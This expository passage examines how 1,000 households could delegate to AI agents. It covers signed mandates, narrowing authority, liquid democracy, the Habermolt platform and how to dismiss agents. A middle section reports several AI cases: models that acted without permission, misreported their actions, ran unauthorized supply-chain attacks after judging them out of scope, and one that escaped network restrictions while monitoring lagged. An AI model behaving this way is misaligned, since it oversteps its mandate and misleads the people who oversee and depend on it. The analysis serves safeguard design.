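A supplier cannot telephone 1,000 households to ask what their agent may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a digital mandate that it could check automatically. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols for permissions and logins. With OAuth, for example, a traveller can let a calendar service read an airline itinerary. The proposal works as follows:

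1. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed ID token, a digital record of who the user is.
2. The user registers the agent, which gets its own token. This contains a unique identifier and can also describe what the agent can and cannot do.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens. It sets out the permitted acts, any conditions and an expiry date, and it can include an address for checking whether the user has cancelled it.
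4. The agent presents the tokens. The counterparty checks that the signatures are valid, the tokens belong together, the mandate has not expired and the proposed act is within its scope.

The signature depends on a secret key that only the user should have. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and changing even one digit of the price limit makes the signature invalid.

South and colleagues expect counterparties to rely less on apparent authority as a result. In the example, a supplier that read "24 months" in the token could not claim it believed the agent could sign for 36. But their design starts from an individual user, so a group would need either a token from every household or one from a body such as a cooperative. A cooperative's token would show that somebody used its key, but not that the meeting that approved the mandate was valid.

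Writing the limits is also difficult. Software can easily enforce "at most 25 cents", but not "no unfair exit fees". South and colleagues think instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They suggest having a language model translate them into precise rules, which the user then checks. They recommend starting with the files and accounts an agent may use, because these are easier to list than every task it might perform. The agent can ask for approval in unusual cases, but users who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

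### Narrowing the authority at each step

When an agent passes on part of its authority, the recipient should never get more authority than the agent has. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call this attenuation. They argue that OAuth tokens work poorly for long chains of delegation, because each link needs another token and a token's contents can't change after it is issued. They would treat each delegation as a contract whose conditions the system checks each time the recipient acts. A permission could last for ten seconds, for example, or apply only on secure hardware.

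Some tokens use cryptography to enforce narrowing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of such methods, mentions a type called Macaroons. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new signature from the restriction and the token's current signature, then passes on the token with only the new signature. The recipient can add more restrictions in the same way but cannot recover the earlier signature to remove any.

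If *L*₁, *L*₂, … *L*ₖ are the limits written at each link in a chain, the last agent's real limit is the smallest of them:

effective limit = min(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₖ)

Similarly, the last agent may do only what every link permits. Suppose the shared agent appoints a negotiating agent, which then appoints a specialist in wind tariffs:

| | Highest price it may offer | Expiry | Budget for outside services | May it sign? |
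|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared agent | 25 cents | 31 March | $10,000 | Yes, if 3 of 5 trustees approve |
| Negotiating agent | 24 cents | 15 March | $6,000 | No |
| Wind specialist, as written | 26 cents | 30 April | $2,000 | Yes |
| Wind specialist, in effect | 24 cents | 15 March | $2,000 | No |

The negotiating agent wrote a mandate that was too generous, but the specialist gained nothing from the mistake. If the specialist spends $1,500 on price forecasts, the system must count that against the specialist's budget and both budgets above it.

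### Spending limits and simultaneous requests

Narrowing each mandate does not keep their total within the limit. Suppose the shared agent also appoints a contract-checking agent with a budget of $6,000. This budget and the negotiating agent's $6,000 are each below the $10,000 limit, but together they come to $12,000. If both agents ask to spend $6,000 at the same moment, the system may check each request against the full $10,000 and approve both.

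*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure and a remedy. The paper comes from ChainIT, a company that promotes its own system for checking authority. Before paying, the system checks the balance and reserves the money in one indivisible step. One request therefore reserves $6,000, and the other fails because only $4,000 is left.

If a payment definitely fails, the system can release the reserved money. If only the confirmation is lost, the system should keep the reservation until somebody finds out what happened. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can repeat it. The buying group has even more reason to protect its limit of one contract this way, since two copies of its agent could otherwise accept two offers at once.

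### Approval by several people

The mandate in the table requires three of the five trustees elected by the households to approve a contract before the agent can sign it, so any three can block it by refusing. Requiring all five would let one absent trustee stop the deal, and requiring only one would let a careless trustee approve it alone.

Suppose each trustee has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw and approving the contract. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them do so is:

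10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

The protection is much weaker if all five rely on the same misleading summary from the agent. They should read the contract itself, or have different advisers check it.

Cryptography can enforce the rule. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to split a secret key among five people so that any three can recover it. The key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point on the curve. Any three points determine this type of curve and so reveal the key, while two points don't rule out any possible key. Newer methods let three people sign together without assembling the key in one place.

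The trustees also need to approve the exact contract the agent will sign. Blackburn and colleagues compute a short code, or digest, from the details of a transaction and tie the approval to it. Changing the price or the recipient changes the digest, so the old approval no longer works.

### Acts within scope that do not serve the purpose

An agent can respect its price limit and still cost its principal money, as Alt did when he bought the ship himself and as Riedl and Desai's shopping agent did when it passed over a cheaper offer. Checking a digital mandate would not reveal this, because the signature is valid, the price is within the limit and the mandate has not expired. Adding "get the best available deal" to the token would not help much, since the supplier cannot see its rivals' offers and has no reason to point out cheaper ones. The trustees could demand to see every offer the agent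 rejected.

A credential also restricts only acts that somebody checks. An agent with permission to bargain might tell a supplier that the group would pay 25 cents, and it might not have to pass a separate permission check before sending that message. Zhou and Zhang point out that completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within its authority.

### Whether models keep to their scope

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that this is a practical problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying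 a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new release date.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. The model had improved at finishing difficult tasks, which may be part of the problem. A buying group, for example, wants a persistent negotiator, but the group's price limit is also an obstacle to a deal, so the agent might try to get past it.

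Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found related problems in GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated security tests the model carried out unauthorized software supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it attacked a target even after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an act was outside its permission and then did it anyway, for example because it thought the act was harmless.

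AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. The results provide little evidence of how often an agent would exceed a price limit in an electricity negotiation, but they show that a model can understand a limit and still break it.

Monitoring helps but may be too slow. Mint also describes a training run on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model got around the network restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. An agent with its own signing key could commit 1,000 households to a contract in that time.

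The group should therefore keep the signing key out of the agent's reach and give the trustees control of it. The group should also get copies of offers and messages directly from suppliers. If the agent misreports what it has done, households that rely on its account may not know enough to ratify or reject a deal.

### When a platform refuses the agent

A website may block an agent even when the agent has a valid mandate and follows it exactly. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a user's AI agent may operate her account. They define a delegation right as the account holder's revocable authority to let an automated proxy use only the privileges she already has. The agent may not bypass security checks or exceed limits on how often it can make requests. This right is a proposal and does not describe current law.

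One economic model has three parties: a user, a firm that provides the agent, and a platform. The user and the firm must invest in making the agent work on the platform before all three bargain over the gains. Each party gets its Shapley value, its average contribution across every order in which the parties could join.

Control over the agent affects how the gains from using it are divided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent creates gains worth $120 when the user, the firm and the platform cooperate. If the platform can block the agent, the gains require all three to agree, so each gets $40, and the user and firm together get $80. If the user and firm have a right to use the agent and could gain $90 without the platform, their joint share of the $120 rises to $110.

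Suppose they could spend $25 on an improvement worth $30, whether or not the platform cooperates. If the platform has a veto, they do not make the improvement, because their joint share rises by only $20. With the right to use the agent, they keep the full $30, so they make it.

If users have complete control, the firm might save money on security while the platform and other customers bear the resulting losses. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer certified delegation, under which a platform must admit agents that meet standards for security, user authorization and record-keeping, but may refuse others. Their simulations support this compromise, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from a real dispute. Much would depend on who sets the standards, since a platform could use demanding ones to keep rivals out.

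American courts have not adopted such a right. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the district court came close to giving the platform complete control. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. The Ninth Circuit lifted the resulting ban in August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September after Amazon challenged it again.

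Amazon then relied more heavily on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse assistant on 20 September, citing conditions of use that its customers had accepted, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Amazon argues that shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a business's decision not to take part. It also says Muse appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

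The case is still open. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a federal judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Winning the appeal over the anti-hacking law has therefore not given Perplexity a general right to enter Amazon's site.

A delegation right would help the buying group's agent collect electricity readings from the households' existing accounts. It would not require a new supplier to negotiate with the agent, because the households don't yet have accounts with that supplier. A digital mandate could reassure a supplier that worries about impostors, but a supplier that prefers to bargain with each household separately can still refuse to deal with the agent. The organisers should check whether suppliers will deal with an agent before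 asking 1,000 households to appoint one.

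## How individual members take back a delegated vote

A household with a personal representative can withdraw its mandate without asking the other 999 households. The best-studied system of this kind is liquid democracy, which was designed for human delegates. Each member can vote directly on an issue or delegate their vote to another member, who can pass it on along with any other votes they hold.

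*Pirates in Wonderland* (Noel, Suzuki and Vetta, 2021) traces optional delegation to the mathematician Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). It credits a 1969 proposal by James C. Miller with letting members take back their delegated votes. Miller also wanted members to be able to choose different delegates for different subjects. Bryan Ford later added the right to pass votes on.

A household that delegates its votes on prices, suppliers and signing to different neighbours can give the same kind of contradictory instructions as a majority.

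A member of a liquid democracy can also vote directly without ending the delegation. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in LiquidFeedback, a widely studied voting platform. When a member acts directly on an issue, the software suspends the delegation for that issue, and the delegate continues to vote for the member on everything else. The buying group could use the same rule for AI representatives. A household could vote on the one contract it cares about and leave the rest to its representative.

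### One withdrawal in a small group

Suppose seven households are voting on a wind tariff. Ana has delegated to Ben, who has delegated to Carla. Dan has also delegated to Carla, and Finn has delegated to Eva. Carla votes for the tariff, while Eva and Gita vote against it. Before voting closes, Ben decides to vote against it himself.

| Who votes | Position | Votes before Ben steps in | Votes afterwards |
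|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | for | 4 (Carla, Ben, Ana, Dan) | 2 (Carla, Dan) |
| Ben | against | none | 2 (Ben, Ana) |
| Eva | against | 2 (Eva, Finn) | 2 (Eva, Finn) |
| Gita | against | 1 | 1 |
| Result | | passes, 4 to 3 | fails, 5 to 2 |

When Ben moved his vote away from Carla, Ana's moved too, because she had delegated it to him. Noel and colleagues write that "delegation is transitive, but trust is not". Ana may have trusted Carla's judgement more than Ben's. If so, she lost her preferred delegate without doing anything. She can delegate to Carla directly, but only if she notices the change in time.

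Freely revocable delegations may never settle. Suppose Ana most wants Ben to decide, Ben most wants Carla, and Carla most wants Ana. Each would rather vote personally than be represented by the remaining person. If Ana delegates to Ben while Carla casts her own vote, Ben will want to delegate to Carla. Ana's vote would then go to Carla too, so Ana takes it back. Carla now prefers to delegate to Ana, which also sends Ben's vote to Ana, so Ben takes his back. The cycle then repeats with Ana delegating to Ben. A fixed closing time ends the changes, but it favors whoever makes the last one.

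If three members delegate to one another in a circle, none of their votes are cast. If a delegate forgets to vote, everyone who relied on that delegate also loses their vote.

### How the right to withdraw limits a delegate

A delegate with many votes depends on the people who supplied them. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2020) compares two groups of four voters in which three votes are enough to win. In one group, voters 1, 2 and 3 each delegate directly to voter 4. In the other, voter 1 delegates to voter 2, who delegates to voter 3, who delegates to voter 4. Voter 4 nominally holds all four votes in both groups.

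Suppose each of the other three is equally likely to stay or leave. With direct delegations, voter 4 can still win if at least two of them stay, which has a probability of 1/2. In the chain, voters 2 and 3 must both stay, which has a probability of only 1/4. Voter 3 has considerable power without casting a vote, because leaving would also cut off voters 1 and 2.

Grossi and colleagues extend this reasoning to a delegate's expected number of votes. If each person leaves their vote delegated with probability *p*, a delegate at the end of a chain of *ℓ* people can expect:

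1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*ℓ* votes

With *p* = 0.5 and ten people in the chain, this comes to just under two votes, although the delegate nominally has 11. Grossi and colleagues conclude that passing votes along a chain limits a delegate's power when members can suspend their delegations. One of them, Andreas Nitsche, co-wrote a book on the principles of LiquidFeedback.

The conclusion depends heavily on *p*. If only 2% of members vote for themselves, as few as answered the organisers' letter, *p* is 0.98 and the same delegate can expect about ten of the 11 votes. Many direct delegations to one person are a greater danger than long chains. If all 999 other households delegated directly to one person, that person could expect about 980 votes (1 + 999 × 0.98). The right to withdraw limits a delegate's power only if members use it or the delegate believes they might.

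### Why better-informed delegates can make a group less accurate

People often delegate because someone else knows more. That can still make the group's decision worse. Suppose 101 voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter has a 60% chance of choosing it. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of a correct majority is:

the sum, from *k* = 51 to 101, of C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*) ≈ 98%

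Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. If everyone delegates to one person who is right 70% of the time, the group is right 70% of the time. Each vote now comes from someone better informed, but the mistakes no longer cancel out. With five such delegates, each holding about a fifth of the votes, the majority would be right about 84% of the time, which is still worse than no delegation.

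Delegating to one person can be better than a direct vote. If each of the 101 voters were right only 40% of the time, a direct vote would succeed about 2% of the time, while a single delegate from the group would succeed 40% of the time.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia generalised this in *Liquid Democracy*. In their model, each voter knows some of the others and may delegate only to acquaintances who are more likely to be right by at least a fixed margin. This assumption favours delegation because no vote goes to someone less competent. Votes are otherwise independent, and the weighted majority decides.

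"Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective" proves that no local method for deciding who delegates to whom can both do no harm and have positive gain. A method is local if each voter decides using only information about the people that voter knows. It does no harm if any loss in accuracy compared with direct voting disappears as the group grows. It has positive gain if it makes some large groups more accurate than direct voting by at least a fixed amount.

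The proof starts from the fact that a method that ever improves on direct voting must sometimes have a voter delegate. Suppose it does so, with some probability, for voters who know a certain number of people, *k* of whom are better informed. Kahng and colleagues construct a large group in which many voters are in this position and all know the same *k* experts. They arrange the rest of the group so that a direct vote would almost certainly be correct. Under the method, however, enough voters delegate to the experts that the group is wrong whenever all the experts are wrong. If each expert is right with probability *q*, this happens with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, which doesn't shrink as the group grows. With two experts who are each right 70% of the time, it is 9%.

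Each voter in that group delegates to someone who knows more, which is not an obvious mistake, but none of them can see how many others are doing the same.

A central organiser can see this. Kahng and colleagues show that capping the votes any delegate may hold solves the problem, provided no voter is almost certain to be right or wrong. Their proof requires the cap to grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the group's size. For 1,000 households that square root is about 2.6, but the theorem describes very large groups and does not set a cap for a group of this size.

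### Critics and defenders

*A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2019) considers a group with one expert, some followers who can delegate to that expert, and many people whose votes are already certain.

Suppose there are 100 followers and the expert is right 70% of the time. If the committed voters are split so that the correct side needs all 101 remaining votes, the followers should all delegate, which gives the group a 70% chance of deciding correctly. If only half delegate, the other 50 must all vote correctly on their own, which almost never happens. But if the split means the correct side needs slightly fewer votes than the followers would normally supply on their own, direct voting would almost always succeed, while heavy delegation would fail whenever the expert was wrong.

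The followers know the same people in both cases, so a local method has to treat them alike. Caragiannis and Micha prove that any such method can be almost 50 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than the better of direct voting and full delegation. They also show that delegating to less-informed people sometimes helps considerably, and that finding the best set of delegations is computationally hard even for a central planner. The first two results also apply to ordinary proxy voting because they do not depend on passing votes along chains.

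They also doubt that people recognise who is better informed. Someone who is right only 10% of the time is confident in the wrong answer, and will think a person who is right 70% of the time is badly misinformed. Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that people mostly choose delegates by reputation, long before they have an opinion on a particular issue. That seems right, but they also expect voters to review past decisions and gradually stop trusting false experts, which requires more attention than most members seem to give.

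The main mathematical reply is Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, a paper later retitled *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*. It drops the fixed social network, so that any voter can delegate to any other, and draws each voter's competence at random. It then considers three patterns of delegation:

- Everyone has the same chance of delegating, and those who do pick someone more competent at random.
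- Less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they pick anyone at random.
- Everyone has the same chance of delegating, and competent people are somewhat more likely to be picked.

In large groups, the delegations under all three spread out enough, with high probability, to avoid harm and produce a gain. In the last two, the largest number of votes anyone holds grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size, so making the group 1,000 times larger might only double that number. Halpern and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy can regulate itself without a central planner.

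The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Kahng and colleagues show that concentration can be disastrous in some networks, and Halpern and colleagues show that it is unlikely if people choose more or less independently. In practice, a buying group in which one household runs a popular energy blog looks more like Kahng and colleagues' model, because its members are less likely to choose independently.

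All these results also assume that there is a correct answer. They apply if the households are trying to work out which supplier is most likely to go bankrupt, but are of little use for deciding whether to pay extra for wind power, where the households want different things.

### Delegation in practice

The German Pirate Party adopted LiquidFeedback in 2010. Halpern and colleagues recall that a linguistics professor at the University of Bamberg collected so many delegations that, according to *Der Spiegel*, his "vote was like a decree". But a 2015 analysis of the platform by Christoph Kling and colleagues found, as Kahng and colleagues summarize it, that members with a lot of voting weight used it reasonably.

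Butterworth and Booth, drawing on Kling's analysis and the party's own statistics, report that the share of registered users who were still active fell over time to about 10%. Users counted as inactive if they had not logged in for 180 days. Delegated votes rose to about 80% of the total. In the 2012 data, their share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the issue.

Butterworth and Booth extrapolate that in a mature system about 90% of votes would be delegated, nearly all of them by people who had chosen a delegate before the issue arose. They regard this as the intended result, since it spares people from studying every question. But the party's data do not distinguish between a delegation made last week and one left over from years earlier, so one cannot tell from them how often members changed delegates, or how many would have done so if they had been paying attention.

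Votes also concentrate in decentralized autonomous organizations, online bodies whose members vote with digital tokens. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, cite several studies in which a small group of delegates controlled most of the voting power. They attribute this partly to visibility, because members tend to follow delegates they can see are popular, and someone paying a bribe can check that a member has delegated as promised.

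The proposed remedy is to keep delegations secret until the votes are counted. Each voter also ranks several delegates and can supply a fallback ballot, which counts if none of them votes. In simulations based on real voting data, about 3% of votes were lost when popular delegates failed to vote. With public delegations and only one delegate per voter, the loss reached 49% in the worst case. The fallback ballot would suit the buying group even without secret delegations. For example, a household might instruct the system to vote for the lowest fixed price if its representative stops working.

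### How Habermolt lets people correct their agents

The most direct evidence on whether people correct AI representatives comes from Habermolt, the experimental platform on which agents expressed similar opinions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people's agents discuss political, social and ethical questions in their absence. When the paper was written, the site had hosted 140 discussions involving 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

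An agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a single document, its memory. It checks the open discussions on a schedule the user sets and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It writes a short opinion, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposals. The platform combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares proposals in pairs and can pick a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

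Participants don't have to be online at the same time. When an agent adds a proposal, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier participant's ranking until their agents next look at it. Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and proposals whenever they like, and the platform then recalculates the winner.

A user can also ask for an interview about a particular topic before the agent takes part. Low and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of agents' opinions, which is higher for texts that are more alike. It averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those that followed a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words.

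The difference suggests that the agents partly filled gaps in their knowledge with the model's usual answer. The evidence is tentative because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and users were not randomly assigned to them. More notes did not solve the problem, since opinions based on longer memories were, if anything, slightly more alike.

### Statements that everyone accepts but nobody can carry out

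Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the discussions. They wanted statements to be representative, so that participants would recognise their own views, and actionable, so that an official could draft a policy from them. No method ranked first on both criteria. Few people would object to "AI systems should be transparent", but it doesn't specify who must do what. A statement that names an institution and a deadline is easier to act on, but more people may reject it.

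Two AI judges both rated the platform's method the most representative. Asking a model once for the most specific position the majority would support produced the most actionable statements. On a five-point scale for actionability, one judge gave these statements an average of 3.9 and the other gave them 2.9, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for the platform's method.

Estimates of how much representativeness the specific statements gave up depended on which model was the judge. Each model compared the statements with a standard summary from each participant's point of view. With GPT as the judge, the specific statements won 26% of these comparisons, compared with 62% for the platform's method. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 87% and 93%. The loss could therefore be severe or fairly small, and the human users were not asked to make the comparison themselves.

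For the buying group, "a fair price from a responsible supplier" would be no clearer than "get us the best deal". The households should see the specific version of the instruction before they vote.

### Why corrections were rare and did not reach earlier opinions

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only eight had revised one. They mostly wanted to change the emphasis. One changed "essential" to "supporting", some added a consideration their agent had left out, and another complained that they didn't understand the text.

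Asking the agent for a rewrite did not always help. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent added the point but kept its argument for world government, and the user gave up. Low and colleagues recorded only 12 such exchanges, nine of which ended with a saved revision. About half of the complaints followed an email asking people to review a risky-looking opinion, so even this low number was partly due to prompting.

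A correction usually updated the agent's memory as well, but the agent used the new memory only for later contributions. Habermolt stores the memory as one block of text and does not record which part of it led to which opinion. If the memory wrongly recorded that a user opposed nuclear power, the platform could not find the other discussions in which the agent had relied on that error. The user had to find and correct each one, which would take longer the more the agent had done.

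Low and colleagues propose dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each to the opinions it influenced. They also propose asking users whether the agent made a mistake or the users changed their minds. A household's representative would need the same distinction. If it misunderstood the household's view on exit fees, its earlier votes were wrong when it cast them, and it should list every open vote affected by the mistake. If the household has changed its mind, those votes were right at the time, but the household may still want to change any that remain open.

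It would be easy to conclude that the other 83 users were satisfied. But the share who revise depends on two things:

share who revise = share misrepresented × share of those people who notice and act

The observed revision rate is 8 ÷ 91, or about 9%. If everyone who was misrepresented noticed and revised, about 9% were misrepresented, but if only one in ten did, the figure would be about 88%. The revision rate is consistent with either figure. Both estimates also assume that nobody revised because they had changed their minds.

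Many users probably did not notice. Habermolt is meant to work while they are away, and its weekly email highlights just one of the agent's recent actions. The average agent had written about 15 opinions, so reviewing them at that pace would take more than three months. An AI model chooses which action to highlight by looking for conflicts with the agent's memory, so an opinion that repeats an error in that memory will look safe.

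The buying group could learn more by showing a random sample of households how their representatives voted and asking whether they agree. Before an important decision closes, it should also send every household its representative's intended vote, with a button to change the household's vote. Many households will still ignore the message, but those who care won't have to search for the vote or for a way to change it.

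### When 1,000 representatives share one model

Suppose 1,000 households each have their own AI representative with one vote, and none delegates to another. The register of delegations would list 1,000 equal votes, so a cap would have no effect. But if the same model runs all the representatives, a single flaw in it can affect every vote.

*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem among human voters. In its model, people delegate their votes, a public report appears, and then the delegates vote. The report may make some delegates more reliable and others less so. The paper shows that choosing delegates by their average reliability can harm the group.

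In a made-up group of 1,000 households, 101 are enthusiasts who follow energy news. They are right 95% of the time when the latest report is accurate and 40% of the time when it is misleading. Both kinds of report are equally likely, so the enthusiasts are right 67.5% of the time on average. The other 899 households ignore the news and are right 60% of the time.

If everyone votes directly, the majority is almost always right, whether or not the report is accurate. If the 899 divide their votes evenly among the enthusiasts, the group is almost always right after an accurate report but only about 2% of the time after a misleading one. Overall, it is right about half the time. No enthusiast controls much more than 1% of the votes, so the usual measures of concentration would show no problem. Gilbert and colleagues propose, among other solutions, delegating only to people who would be more reliable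 both when the report is accurate and when it is misleading.

They do not study AI, but representatives that share a model also share a source of error. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If the errors of *n* representatives are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent representatives:

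*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

For illustration, with 1,000 representatives, the answer is about ten if the correlation is 0.1 and about 91 if it is 0.01.

The model influences how the representatives vote in cases that the households' instructions leave open. Representatives with clear and different instructions should still vote differently, so the model does not hold 1,000 votes as a delegate can. But if an update makes the model slightly less likely to choose small suppliers, and 5% of the 1,000 representatives change their votes as a result, the developer has changed 50 votes, perhaps without intending to. A household that notices can withdraw its mandate and vote for itself, but that takes back only one of those 50 votes.

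Habermolt is some evidence that representatives can converge in this way, though similar wording does not prove similar votes, and its users may simply have agreed with each other. Using several models may not be enough to prevent convergence. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, had an average similarity of 0.747, almost the same as those from Habermolt's own agents. Mixing models could also give some households more influence than others, as Anthis and colleagues found. Asking each household about the decision at hand looks more promising, because the representative then has less to guess.

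Li and Pournaras warn that when several voters delegate to the same model, one failure or bias affects all their votes. Fallback ballots would protect the households if the model went offline, but not if it kept running and made mistakes. To catch such mistakes, the organisers could repeat their test of the representatives on old offers after every update. If many votes change in the same direction although no household has changed its instructions, the group should return to the earlier version of the model or let the households vote directly.

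## How a group dismisses a shared agent, and what happens to acts under way

A household can end its personal representative's mandate on its own, but it needs the support of other households to dismiss a shared agent. Suppose the buying group's agent has been talking to suppliers for two months, and some members now think it favours one of them. The group needs rules for who may start a dismissal, what share of the members must agree, and who acts for the group in the meantime. It could let a single household start the process but require 501 votes to dismiss the agent. While the members decide, the group could suspend the agent's power to sign or leave it in place.

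### How other groups remove a representative

Voters, workers and the beneficiaries of trusts can all remove people who act for them, under very different rules:

| Procedure | Who may start it | What share must agree | Who acts meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of California's governor | Voters, with signatures equal to 12% of the votes at the last election for governor | A majority of votes cast | The governor |
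| Recall of a British MP | The Speaker, after a prison sentence, a long suspension from the Commons or a conviction for false expenses | 10% of the constituency's registered voters | The MP |
| Decertification of an American union | Workers, with signatures from 30% of those the union represents | The union loses its position unless it wins a majority of votes cast | The union |
| Removal of a trustee under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted | One beneficiary, a fellow trustee or the person who created the trust | None, because a court decides | The trustee, unless the court suspends him |

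Decertification ends a union's right to bargain for a group of workers, and American law limits when the workers may ask for it. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs decertification votes, normally refuses petitions for a year after it certifies a union. A contract between the union and the employer then blocks petitions for up to three years, except during a 30-day window that in most industries opens 90 days before the contract expires. Workers who turn against their union two months into a three-year contract therefore have to wait about two and a half years to petition.

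This rule protects a continuing relationship, since the union administers the contract and handles grievances under it. A buying group needs the rule less, because its agent's main job is over once it has signed an electricity contract, and that contract binds the households whether or not they keep the agent.

The rule for trustees deals better with inattentive members. One beneficiary can start the process because a judge weighs the reasons for removal and doesn't count signatures. But going to court is slow and expensive. A buying group could get a similar result more cheaply by naming an arbitrator in the mandate.

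### How easy dismissal should be

Dismissing software is a less serious step than dismissing a person, because the group can restart the same system the next day if the dismissal was a mistake. The threat of dismissal is also one of the few penalties that affect the firm behind the agent, because the firm would lose its fee. If the group enrolled members by default, easy dismissal partly makes up for the fact that most of them never consented.

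On the other hand, members who lose a vote could use dismissal to reopen it. If the group rejected the night tariff, the 400 car owners could keep petitioning against the agent until everyone else got tired of voting. A supplier that dislikes a tough negotiator might pay for the campaign. American labour law forbids employers to organise decertification petitions for much the same reason. An agent that could lose its mandate any week might also prefer deals that look good at first, such as a low price for three months followed by a steep rise. Slow dismissal may also help in bargaining.

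The group can avoid much of this conflict by making suspension easy and dismissal harder. A suspended agent can't sign anything, but it keeps its records and can resume work if the complaint turns out to be wrong. The main drawback is that a good offer may expire during the suspension.

### Why a 30% petition can fail

Suppose the buying group copies the 30% threshold from American labour law, so that a petition needs 300 signatures. If *a* is the share of households paying attention, *w* is the share of those who want the agent gone and will sign, and *t* is the threshold, a petition succeeds only if:

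*a* × *w* ≥ *t*

If 9% of the households pay attention and all 90 of them sign, the petition to dismiss the agent still falls 210 signatures short. The 9% is an illustration, though it happens to match the share of Habermolt users who revised an opinion.

A 10% threshold would fail too. In 2018 the House of Commons suspended the MP Ian Paisley for failing to declare holidays that Sri Lanka's government had paid for. This led to a recall petition in his constituency, North Antrim. 9.4% of voters signed it, 444 short of the number required, so he kept his seat.

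With a 5% threshold, 50 signatures would be enough, or 56% of the attentive households. But a small, unrepresentative group could easily collect 50 signatures, so the petition should trigger a vote rather than remove the agent by itself. The voting rules raise the same problem. 90 voters can't form a majority of all members, but if dismissal needs only a majority of votes cast, 46 households could decide for 1,000.

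A ballot sent to every household should reach more people than a petition that members have to find for themselves. The organisers should include a short statement from each side and an answer button. The agent should not write the statements or count the votes.

### Remedies that need less attention

**Automatic expiry** ends an agent's authority even if nobody is watching. But a deadline, such as the buying group's at the end of March, also stops good agents. Suppose the households' old tariff costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour more than the contract a good agent was about to sign. The group uses 4,000,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so a month's delay costs its members about $3,300 in total, far less than the $80,000 they lost in the earlier example of an unauthorized third year.

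**A renewal vote** shifts the work of gathering support from the agent's opponents, who would otherwise have to petition, to its supporters. If the mandate ends unless a majority of voters renew it, opponents no longer need 300 signatures. But turnout may still be only 90 households, and a quorum of 200 would then end every mandate, however good the agent. Renewal without a quorum makes more sense for an agent that only collects offers. The power to sign should lapse unless turnout is reasonably high, because a wrong signature does more harm than a short delay.

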